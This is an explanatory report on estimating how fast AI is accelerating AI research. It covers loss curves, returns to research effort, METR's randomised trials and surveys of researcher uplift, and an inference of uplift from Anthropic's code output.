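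Most of the recent fall in loss happened in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

This does not mean that algorithmic efficiency grew seven times as fast. OpenAI's chart has dates rather than training compute on its horizontal axis, so it cannot separate better algorithms from larger training runs. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against compute. Each further equal reduction in loss also tends to require a larger increase in effective compute, so the slope of the curve is not a rate of efficiency growth.

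The acceleration may partly reflect earlier problems at OpenAI. Forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that fixing the problem in early 2026 let it apply two years of accumulated research at once and then increase compute quickly. If so, the steep fall is partly a delayed gain, and an average over the whole period would be a better guide to the pace of research.

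The measurement may also have affected the shape of the curve. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. Ord suspects that the shape is an artefact. The post doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small.

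Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December 2026, in an article by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. The curve runs from Claude 1 to unreleased internal models. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only its shape is comparable with OpenAI's, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. For example, Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token even if the model is no better at predicting text.

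### What loss leaves out

Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He compares loss with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many tests. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
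| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning model o1 has the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Measuring algorithmic progress by loss alone would show almost none between GPT-4o and o3, even though the improvement was large.

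This also explains why OpenAI's loss curve is nearly flat over a period of rapid progress. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4, but its loss was only slightly lower. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that OpenAI's progress over those years came almost entirely from post-training, except for GPT-4.5, which was a larger model.

The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but broad capability indices, including the ECI, showed no similar break in trend. METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). If so, a model could become much better at predicting the next token without improving equally on tasks that require long answers.

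### What Anthropic disclosed about compute

Kaplan's article also reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. According to Kaplan, public estimates of their training compute, which are used to calculate the residual, have typically been too high, and algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years.

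backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the limit applies to reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" still allows Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

Overestimating compute biases the estimated rate of algorithmic progress only if the size of the error changes over time. If outsiders overestimated every model's compute by a factor of three, their estimate of compute growth would still be right. But if they overestimated recent models by more than older ones, they credited compute with some of the improvement that came from algorithms. If the overestimate grew threefold over two years, the true annual rate of algorithmic progress would be about 1.7 times the estimate, so an estimate of 6x a year should have been about 10x.

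Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible, because the limit of 10^26 operations applies to training a single model, and the experiments that led to that model could have used much more compute.

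## Estimating the returns to research effort

We can infer little about the loop from the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency unless we also know how much research effort produced it. A tripling of efficiency in a year would mean that good ideas are still easy to find if effort grew by 10%, but hard to find if effort had to grow tenfold. The returns to research effort, r, are the number of doublings of efficiency per doubling of cumulative effort.

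### The growth ratio

On a steady path, r equals the growth rate of efficiency, g_A, divided by the growth rate of effort, g_R. The Jones law also describes what happens off that path. Taking its logarithm and differentiating over time gives

rate of change of ln(g_A) = λ × g_R − β × g_A

Setting the left side to zero recovers the ratio:

r = λ / β = g_A / g_R

Cumulative effort grows at the same rate as current effort on such a path, so the ratio matches the definition of r in doublings.

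Growth tends to return to the steady path after a disturbance, but this takes time. Suppose that r is 1, β is 0.5, and efficiency and effort both triple every year until effort starts to grow ninefold a year. Efficiency growth then takes about a year to get halfway to its new rate. Estimating r by dividing efficiency's growth rate by effort's gives 0.5 just after the change and 0.75 a year later, although r has been 1 throughout.

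### How fast research effort grows

The growth rate of research effort is a weighted average of the growth rates of human researchers (L), experiment compute (E) and inference compute for AI researchers (K):

g_R = S_L × g_L + S_E × g_E + S_K × g_K

The right weights are elasticities, which nobody has measured. Cunningham and colleagues use each input's share of research spending instead.

Suppose a company spends $40 million on researchers and $60 million on compute. Hiring 1% more researchers costs $0.4 million, and buying 1% more compute costs $0.6 million. If the company has divided its budget well, an extra dollar adds the same amount of research effort whether it goes to researchers or compute, because otherwise the company would shift money to the one that adds more. So 1% more compute adds 1.5 times as much effort as 1% more researchers. If doubling both inputs also doubles effort,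 the two elasticities must add up to one, so they are 0.4 for researchers and 0.6 for compute, the same as the spending shares. The doubling assumption is harmless because effort is only an index, and λ absorbs any diminishing returns.

Cunningham and colleagues argue that spending shares are informative even though companies don't always divide their budgets well, because the shares reflect what a company believes each input is worth. Shortages are a bigger problem, because when a company cannot buy as many chips as it wants at the current price, compute's share of spending understates its elasticity.

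Public data on the inputs are patchy. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's AI computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year. They also cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If the rest was spent on compute, and companies' compute grew as fast as the world's, effort grew 2.8- to 3.2-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues assume threefold. Epoch AI's newer estimate, from October 2026, is that chip sales have grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, effort would have grown 2.3- to 2.7-fold a year.

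These figures leave out inference compute, because AI companies do not publish what they spend on running AI researchers. Research effort could also be estimated from total research spending, since its growth equals the growth of spending minus the growth of input prices. But no existing price index suits AI research, where compute gets cheaper quickly and wages do not.

### The ratio in numbers

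The formula needs continuous growth rates, which are the natural logarithms of the yearly multiples. A tripling is ln 3, or about 1.10, and a sixfold increase is ln 6, or about 1.79. If efficiency grows sixfold while effort triples, r is 1.79 / 1.10, or about 1.6, rather than 2.

| Yearly growth of efficiency | r if effort doubles | r if effort triples | r if effort quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
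| 1.5 times | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 times | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the pretraining estimate of threefold efficiency growth, so their r is 1. The sixfold rate comes from the capability index, and the tenfold rate is Ho's best guess for all training. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the lowest rate, for progress at small scale, to Gundlach's team. This rate matters if algorithms have improved mainly because training runs grew.

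The dispute over efficiency growth adds more uncertainty to r than the missing data on effort does. With effort tripling, Ho's 80% interval for efficiency growth, a factor of 2 to 50, gives an r between 0.6 and 3.6.

The two growth rates also have to cover the same kind of work. The sixfold and tenfold rates include gains from better training data, but the estimate of effort leaves out what companies spend on data. If that spending grew faster than the other inputs, the ratio overstates the returns. The periods should match too. The threefold rate comes from models released up to 2023, before most of the hiring in the staff figures.

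### Estimates from older kinds of software

Some older fields of software have longer records than language models do. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated r for five of them:

| Field | Progress in efficiency | Simple growth ratio | Full estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 55% a year | 2.4 | 0.83 | About 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Doubled every 9 months, 2012–2022 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
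| Reinforcement learning | Doubled every 11 months, 2015–2019 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | Doubled every 2 years, 1997–2018 | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | Doubled every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

(The chess interval follows from the published standard error of 0.15.)

The chess figures come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers record how much each new version improves its playing strength, and Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They measured effort by the number of tests developers ran each day to check proposed changes. The resulting 255 observations of efficiency were enough to fit the Jones law directly while allowing for random jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a neural network.

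Chess also shows that the simple ratio can be far too high. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, which gives a ratio of 2.4, almost three times the full fit's estimate of 0.83. At an r of 0.83, 23% annual growth in testing can sustain only about 19% annual growth in efficiency. If the full fit is right, Stockfish's efficiency was growing much faster than it could sustain, because its developers were still using up early, easy improvements. Language models are a young field too, so their growth ratio could be too high for the same reason.

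For each of the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had a single average rate of progress, which they compared with the number of authors publishing on the subject. Because one number cannot determine all the parameters of the Jones law, they used Bayesian inference, which starts from a broad range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. Their starting range for r had a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5.

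A single observation narrowed this range a great deal, partly because of the set-up. Erdil and colleagues had to choose in advance what rate of progress to treat as normal, and progress much slower than that tends to produce a low estimate of returns. With only one observation, nobody can check how well a model fits. The median estimates of λ in these four fields are all above one, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. That is hard to believe, but the intervals are wide enough to include lower values.

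Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of this research, gives chess the most weight because the chess data are the best. It concludes that returns above one are plausible but not strongly supported by the evidence. There is also a case for giving computer vision more weight than chess, because it more closely resembles modern AI.

Later models have nonetheless used these estimates. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, sets the default returns to software research at 1.25. It cites the same estimates as the source and lists chess among the fields they cover, though the full chess estimate is well below one. Several models that put r a little above one may therefore be based on the same few observations.

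### Forethought's adjustments

Forethought wanted to know what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. It started from the computer vision estimate of 1.4 and adjusted it for differences between that history and its scenario:

1. Better capabilities raise the estimate to 2.8. A company can use a gain in training efficiency to train a smarter model, which is worth more than extra copies of the old one. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Forethought uses 2.
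2. Post-training raises it to 4. The computer vision data leave out techniques such as fine-tuning and better prompting.
3. Fixed experiment compute lowers it to 3. In the past, researchers could run more experiments every year, but in this scenario they cannot.
4. A fixed scale of hardware lowers it to 1.7. Each increase in scale may have opened up a fresh set of easy discoveries. OpenAI measured progress in image recognition at a fixed level of performance and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, compared with nine months in Epoch AI's data, so Forethought multiplies by 9/16.
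5. Worsening returns lower it to 1.2. Forethought guesses that software can improve by about ten more factors of ten before it reaches its limits, and that r falls to zero in equal steps along the way. Three of those steps by 2030 take off about 0.5.

Forethought then allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction, which gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r. It treats equal proportional steps within this range as equally likely, which puts the probability that r is above one at about 60%.

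The final estimate is close to the starting value only because large adjustments happen to offset each other. It would be 0.6 without the adjustment for capabilities and 2.1 without the one for hardware scale. The evidence for the hardware adjustment is weak, because OpenAI's data end in 2019 and Epoch AI's in 2022, so the difference in doubling times may partly reflect the different periods and methods. Forethought also notes that holding performance fixed does not quite hold hardware scale fixed, since reaching the same performance takes less hardware over time.

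The cut for experiment compute is also a judgement. If experiment compute had grown as fast as the number of researchers and mattered as much as they did, holding it fixed would halve the estimate rather than reduce it by a quarter. Forethought defends the smaller cut by arguing that the most informative experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, so companies could never run many of them, even as their compute grew.

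Forethought's 1.2 includes adjustments for capabilities and experiment compute. Both concern how much research effort rises when algorithms improve, which the transmission factor m already covers. The 1.2 is therefore not directly comparable with the growth ratio, and multiplying it by m would count the same effects twice. Without the two adjustments, the same steps give an r of about 0.8. The adjustments together imply an m of 1.5, and the product of r and m is again 1.2, Forethought's estimate of the loop gain after full automation.

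Five months earlier, Eth and Davidson had suggested a higher range of about 1 to 4. They used the same five fields and added a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an r of about 4. Most programmers do not invent algorithms, however, and Eth and Davidson advise taking this figure with "an especially large grain of salt". They also thought that post-training and better capabilities could each double the estimate. Forethought's figure is lower mainly because of its later adjustments for hardware scale and worsening returns.

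### What counts as research effort

All these estimates depend on counting researchers correctly. AI companies' staff figures include people in sales, law and administration. If a company triples its staff but only doubles its research team, headcount exaggerates the growth of research labour and makes the returns look too low. Author counts can mislead for a different reason: the average researcher may become more or less productive as a field grows.

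The boundary of a field is also unclear. Language model researchers use ideas from computer vision, and companies use ideas from universities. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a young field, a narrow measure of effort often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a smaller base. Suppose efficiency triples each year. If effort inside AI companies also triples, the narrow measure gives an r of 1, but if effort across companies and universities together only doubles, the broad measure gives 1.6. Outside research surely contributes something, but ideas that nobody has tested on large training runs may be of little use to a leading company, so the right measure is probably between the two.

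Longer records don't necessarily help, because efficiency and effort tend to rise together. Erdil and colleagues show this with data on the whole American economy from 1948 to 2014, for which they estimate an r of about 0.25. The number of researchers and productivity have a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 years of data are only as useful as about three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. The ratio λ/β is easier to estimate, but only if we assume that research effort affects progress. The chess data are strong enough to reject the hypothesis that measured research effort has no effect (p = 0.004), but the American data are not.

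Even in chess, rapid progress could increase research effort as well as result from it, because developers may test more ideas when progress looks promising. To separate the two effects, Erdil and colleagues looked for an outside event that changed the amount of testing without directly affecting progress, but they found none they could use.

### When effort stops growing steadily

The growth ratio also assumes that effort grows at a steady rate, which had become doubtful by 2026. In July, when it launched GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, but OpenAI's statement does not show its actual size. A rise from 0.001% to 0.1% would hardly matter, while a rise from 0.2% to 20% would mean that the company had reorganised its research around AI agents.

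Cunningham and colleagues take the report as a sign that research effort is now growing much faster than before. They keep the threefold rate in their calculation because they do not know the spending shares and because their figure for efficiency growth dates from 2024. Their r of 1 is therefore an estimate for the years before AI agents did much of the research. Anyone who combined the faster growth of effort with today's efficiency growth could underestimate r, because efficiency takes time to respond to effort.

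Spending shares also measure a shift like this badly. A chip costs the same whether it runs experiments or coding agents, so moving chips from one use to the other barely changes spending-weighted effort. But a company has reason to move chips to agents if better models have made the agents more useful. Counting chips leaves out that improvement, so it understates the growth of effort and, on a steady path, overstates the returns.

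### Beyond the range of past data

Jones designed his model for whole economies, in which productivity and the number of researchers grow by a few percent a year. Forethought's scenario replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. This 900-fold increase in research labour has no precedent in the historical record.

The model sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. If λ is 0.5, multiplying research effort by ten billion makes progress 100,000 times as fast, so a year of progress takes about five minutes. No large experiment could finish in that time, and many discoveries depend on the results of earlier ones. A value of λ that describes a team growing from 100 people to 300 may be far too high for a jump from 1,000 researchers to a million AI systems.

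The effects of growth in researchers and growth in hardware are just as hard to separate in the historical record. Epoch AI notes that software and hardware have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because faster chips let researchers try more complex ideas. If so, some of the progress behind every estimate of r came from hardware, and the returns to research effort would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing.

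Another decade of similar records would not settle whether r is above one after automation, because effort, compute and efficiency would still have risen together, and the estimate would still describe human researchers with a growing supply of chips. To find out what much more research labour achieves with the same chips, someone would have to vary labour and chips separately.

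## Measuring researcher uplift with trials and surveys

The loop gain also depends on how strongly better algorithms raise research effort (the factor m). Because people still do much of the research, m depends on how much AI helps them. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's useful output while compute stays the same. If a researcher achieves as much in one week with AI as she would in two weeks without it, her uplift is 2.

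Most of the direct evidence comes from METR, which has run two randomised trials and a survey, and from Anthropic, which polled its own staff. The results range from a slowdown to a fourfold increase, partly because the studies covered different people and tools, and partly because they measured different things.

### Time saved and value produced

People change what they work on when AI speeds up some tasks. In a note on this problem, METR (2026) distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is the time saving on the work people did before they had AI. Uplift on new tasks is the time saving on the work they choose to do now. Uplift in value is the increase in what their work is worth.

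In METR's example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and making code changes. Each document or code change takes her an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change but does not help with documents. Her old workload of four documents and four code changes now takes six hours, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or 1.33. If she still splits her day equally, she produces four documents and eight code changes. That would have taken 12 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or 1.5.

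The uplift in value lies between the other two measures. If the value of her day is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, it rises by a factor of 1.41. The three measures diverge as AI improves. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, the uplift in value is 2.24, and the other two measures are 1.67 and 3.

The order holds as long as people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time well. The old-task measure is too low because it ignores the benefit of switching to tasks that AI has made much faster. The new-task measure is too high because it includes tasks that nobody would have done if they took as long as they did before AI, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks".

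A few such tasks can dominate the result. METR imagines someone who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI doesn't speed up the rest of the week's work, the whole week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without it. The speed uplift is 3.9, though the website may add almost nothing to the person's research.

Estimating the loop gain requires uplift in value, but time savings are much easier to measure. METR (2026) analysed transcripts of seven of its technical staff using the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026, and estimated that AI sped up the tasks they gave it by a factor of 1.5 to 13. It treats these figures as a soft upper limit on uplift, because completing the tasks people hand to AI ten times as fast does not make them ten times as productive.

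### The trial with early-2025 tools

METR's first trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Without randomization, developers would use AI mainly where they expected it to help, and a comparison of task times would mix the effect of AI with differences between the tasks.

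Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), which corresponds to an uplift of about 0.84. The developers' estimates of AI's effect were about 40 percentage points too favourable on average, so they thought it had cut their time by roughly a fifth.

Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown finding is out of date. The gap between what people believed and what was measured still matters, because most later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

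### How selection broke the follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. METR (2026) published the results in February 2026:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
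| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the newer intervals include zero. METR also considers the estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

Some developers refused to take part in METR's study because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusing easier. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

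Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. Together the ten tasks take 20 hours with AI and 38 without, an uplift of 1.9. If the developer keeps the last task out of the trial, the trial finds no uplift. But if the developer would never have spent 20 hours on that task, it is a Cadillac task, and the uplift in value is between 1 and 1.9.

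After METR assigned the tasks, some developers did not finish the ones they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of these. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to report how long a task took, because they worked on something else while they waited.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) roughly checks how much selection could matter. It fills in the missing tasks and developers with deliberately high values and gets a speedup of about 20%. The paper does not present this as a best guess, and the true effect among the missing tasks and developers could be even higher than it assumes. METR thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, but the missing developers are probably the most active users of AI, who matter most for the feedback loop.

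METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would stop people from holding back individual tasks, but more of them would refuse to join. Trials of this kind also become more expensive as AI improves, because someone has to be paid to do the same work more slowly without AI.

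### What technical workers report

Surveys avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI to answer one. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. One question asked about speed, meaning how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. Three asked about value:

- how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's
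- how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to replace them
- what fraction of the value of their work they would have produced without AI

The median answers were between 1.4 and 2 on the value questions and 3 on the speed question. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figures, because people take on tasks that AI makes quick. On one of the value questions, the median estimate of uplift was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and the median prediction for March 2027 was 2.5.

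The spread from 1.4 to 2 comes from the wording of the questions. Someone who would need two months without AI to match last month's work should also say they would have produced half the value without it. But the answers to the two questions differed noticeably, which suggests that many people do not have a precise figure in mind.

### Anthropic's staff poll

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, a model they were already using internally. According to Anthropic, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much output as they would have without any AI. In the model's system card, Anthropic gives a geometric mean of about four as well, but notes that the answers varied widely.

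The question was about "the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". Respondents who took this literally estimated uplift on old tasks, so their answers would be a lower limit on uplift in value. METR guesses that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think of their current tasks instead, which would make their answers an upper limit. On that reading, the person with the website could honestly answer 4. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower than the survey answers.

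Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines uplift more strictly, as how many times faster all of Anthropic's technical staff would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, for the company to be just as well off without AI. Its low-confidence guess is about 1.55. If the figure were 4, its forecast for AI that automates coding would shorten from four years to about 1.3.

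Redwood Research also distinguishes speeding up staff from adding staff. Making everyone twice as fast is worth more than hiring twice as many people, so a company that would need four times the staff to replace its AI has an uplift below 4 by the stricter definition. Respondents to METR's survey should therefore have given higher answers to the question about copies than to the one about months, but METR saw no clear difference.

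The guess of 1.55 is one outsider's judgement, and it may be too low. Kwa (2026), for example, infers an uplift above 2 from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce.

### Why self-reports run high

To answer survey questions about uplift, people have to imagine doing their present job without AI, which gets harder the longer they have relied on it. Many also seem to think of the time AI saves on the tasks where it helps most, rather than the value of a whole week's work.

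The people who answer may be unusual too. Only about 2% of those METR emailed responded, and people with strong views about AI are more likely to finish a long survey about it. METR also examined seven respondents who gave answers of at least 10 on two or more value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

METR's employees gave the lowest value estimates of any group. They know about the 2025 trial, so they may have corrected for the usual bias, and METR weakly favors that explanation. Alternatively, they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less in their jobs.

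A survey's set-up can also push answers down. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines an earlier survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic told them on the form that it would use their answers to help rule out a dangerous level of capability, and the lowest option was "less than 50%". It then followed up with the five people whose answers implied greater capability. The original version of METR's review adds that Anthropic's summary counted one missing answer as a "no". Because the survey asked about replacing people rather than helping them, it can't be used to estimate how far off the fourfold figure is.

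METR knows of only one study that compares self-reports with measured effects for the same people and the same quantity, its own 2025 trial. The developers in that trial believed their uplift was about 1.25 when it was about 0.84, an overestimate by a factor of 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce Anthropic's figure from 4 to 2.7 and METR's range from 1.4–2 to 0.9–1.3. But the trial covered only 16 developers using early-2025 tools, so it is a poor basis for correcting later surveys, and the error could easily be larger or smaller now.

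### Open-source developers and frontier researchers

The trials covered open-source developers, who had a median of ten years' experience in the follow-up. Academics and PhD students made up 37% of METR's survey sample, and half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. Only Anthropic's poll covered people who build frontier models.

Uplift at a frontier laboratory could be higher than among open-source developers. Anthropic's researchers had access to a stronger model than the public did, and their company has reorganised much of its engineering around AI agents. They may also be better at using the models they build.

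Other differences suggest that AI may speed up frontier researchers less than open-source developers. Open-source developers spend much of their time on code, where AI is strongest, while frontier researchers also have to choose experiments, judge results and wait for large runs to finish. Anthropic reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals. In a separate survey of 18 employees, only one thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

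All these data also predate Claude Fable 5 and later models. METR wants AI companies to run its survey internally and to ask managers as well as researchers, since managers may judge the value of researchers' work more objectively.

### Total and marginal uplift

These studies all measure total uplift, the effect of AI compared with no AI. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop gain depends instead on marginal uplift, the effect of a slightly better AI, and call for a randomised trial to measure it.

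The change in total uplift between two dates roughly estimates marginal uplift. In METR's survey, the rise from 1.3 to 2 implies that AI increased output by about half in a year. But the estimate relies on people's memories of the year before, and it includes gains from practice and wider use as well as from better models.

Between the two trials, uplift rose by a factor of 1.45, from 0.84 in the original trial to 1.22 among the returning developers. Treating the trials as independent and combining their intervals gives a range of about 1.05 to 2 for this factor, so AI's contribution may have barely changed or may have doubled. Selection adds further uncertainty.

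A more direct trial would randomly assign each task to the current model or an older one. Nobody would have to work without AI, so fewer people would probably refuse to join or hold back tasks. A small improvement would still be hard to measure. The interval for METR's new developers was about 12% either way, too wide to detect the 9% gain per index point that Cunningham and colleagues estimated.

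Two models five points apart would be easier to compare. A gain of 9% per point compounds to 54%, while the 15% per point that their calibration requires for self-sustaining acceleration compounds to about 100%. A trial as precise as METR's could distinguish these gains, although it would measure time saved rather than value. An AI company could run such a trial whenever it finishes a new model, while its researchers still have access to the old one.

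## Inferring researcher uplift from code output

Companies keep a record of the code their staff write, so measuring code output takes neither a survey nor a trial. Anthropic tracks how many lines of code each contributor merges into its codebase per day. This number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and then climbed steeply:

| Quarter | Lines merged per contributor per day, relative to 2021–2024 |
|---|---|
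| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5 times |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 times |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times |

Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the size of the overstatement. He concluded that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled researchers' useful output at Anthropic, with a central estimate of about 2.5 times. This is his own view, and others at METR disagree.

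### From lines of code to research output

Kwa divides research into coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and running experiments. The simplest version of his model uses a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. With this function, the best way to divide the day stays the same however fast coding becomes. Researchers therefore do as much other work as before, and if AI does not help with that work, researcher uplift is

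U = M^β

where M is the factor by which code output has risen. If half of research time used to go on coding, U is 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

The assumption that coding took up half of research time before AI is a guess. Kwa chose it because it is roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says a more thorough analysis should vary it. The uplift estimate depends heavily on this share. Uplift would be 1.9 if the share were 30%, exactly 2 if it were a third, and 4.3 if it were 70%.

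The estimate of 2.8 may be too low, because AI probably helps with more than code. If it also made other work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise to 3.2. Anthropic's staff estimate their own uplift at about four.

### Why the elasticity of substitution hardly matters

The Cobb-Douglas function fixes the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, σ, at one. If the two are more like left and right shoes, σ is lower, and extra code is of little use without more of the other work. If they are more like butter and margarine, σ is higher. Kwa covers these cases with a more general function, in which

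U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

and g is the coding speedup, the factor by which AI raises the amount of code a researcher produces per hour. Anthropic has not published g. But if researchers divide their time well, g is linked to the rise in code output by

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

so for any value of σ, the eightfold rise determines both g and U. Three rows of Kwa's table show the pattern:

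| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

In the first row, researchers have cut coding from half of their time to a sixth, because their other work is the bottleneck. To merge eight times as much code in a third of the hours, they must produce it about 23 times as fast. Much of their uplift comes from the hours freed for other work. In the second row, they code for as long as before, so the speedup equals the rise in output. In the third, code can replace much of the other work, and they spend five-sixths of their time coding. The extra coding hours account for part of the eightfold rise in output, so the speedup is only 4.8.

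The three uplifts are close because a higher σ has two opposite effects on the estimate. It lowers the coding speedup that the data imply, but it also makes any given speedup more valuable, since researchers can shift towards the work that has become cheap. Near σ = 1, raising σ by one unit changes the natural logarithm of U by about

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)² / 2 − ln M]

The squared term represents the higher value of a given speedup, and the other term represents the lower speedup. They cancel when ln M = 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.4. Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close to this, so the estimate changes by only 3% either way between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2.

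The estimate is more sensitive to σ at other levels of output. If code output had risen 20-fold, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.4 at σ = 0.5 and 6.0 at σ = 2. Lines of code will therefore become a worse guide to uplift if output keeps growing.

The eightfold rise also limits how low σ can be. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work (σ = 0), even instant coding would only free the half of the day spent coding, so both kinds of output could at most double. At σ = 0.3, an eightfold rise would require researchers to code 114 times as fast and spend 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa finds that implausible and takes 0.5 as the lowest reasonable value. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing what share of their time its researchers now spend coding. If that share is about the same as before AI, σ is close to one.

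### Low-stakes and high-stakes code

AI may speed up writing a throwaway plotting script much more than writing the code that controls a large training run. Kwa therefore builds a second version of the model with two kinds of code, low-stakes and high-stakes, that cannot easily replace each other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). He assumes the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so a 27-fold speedup on low-stakes code corresponds to a threefold speedup on high-stakes code.

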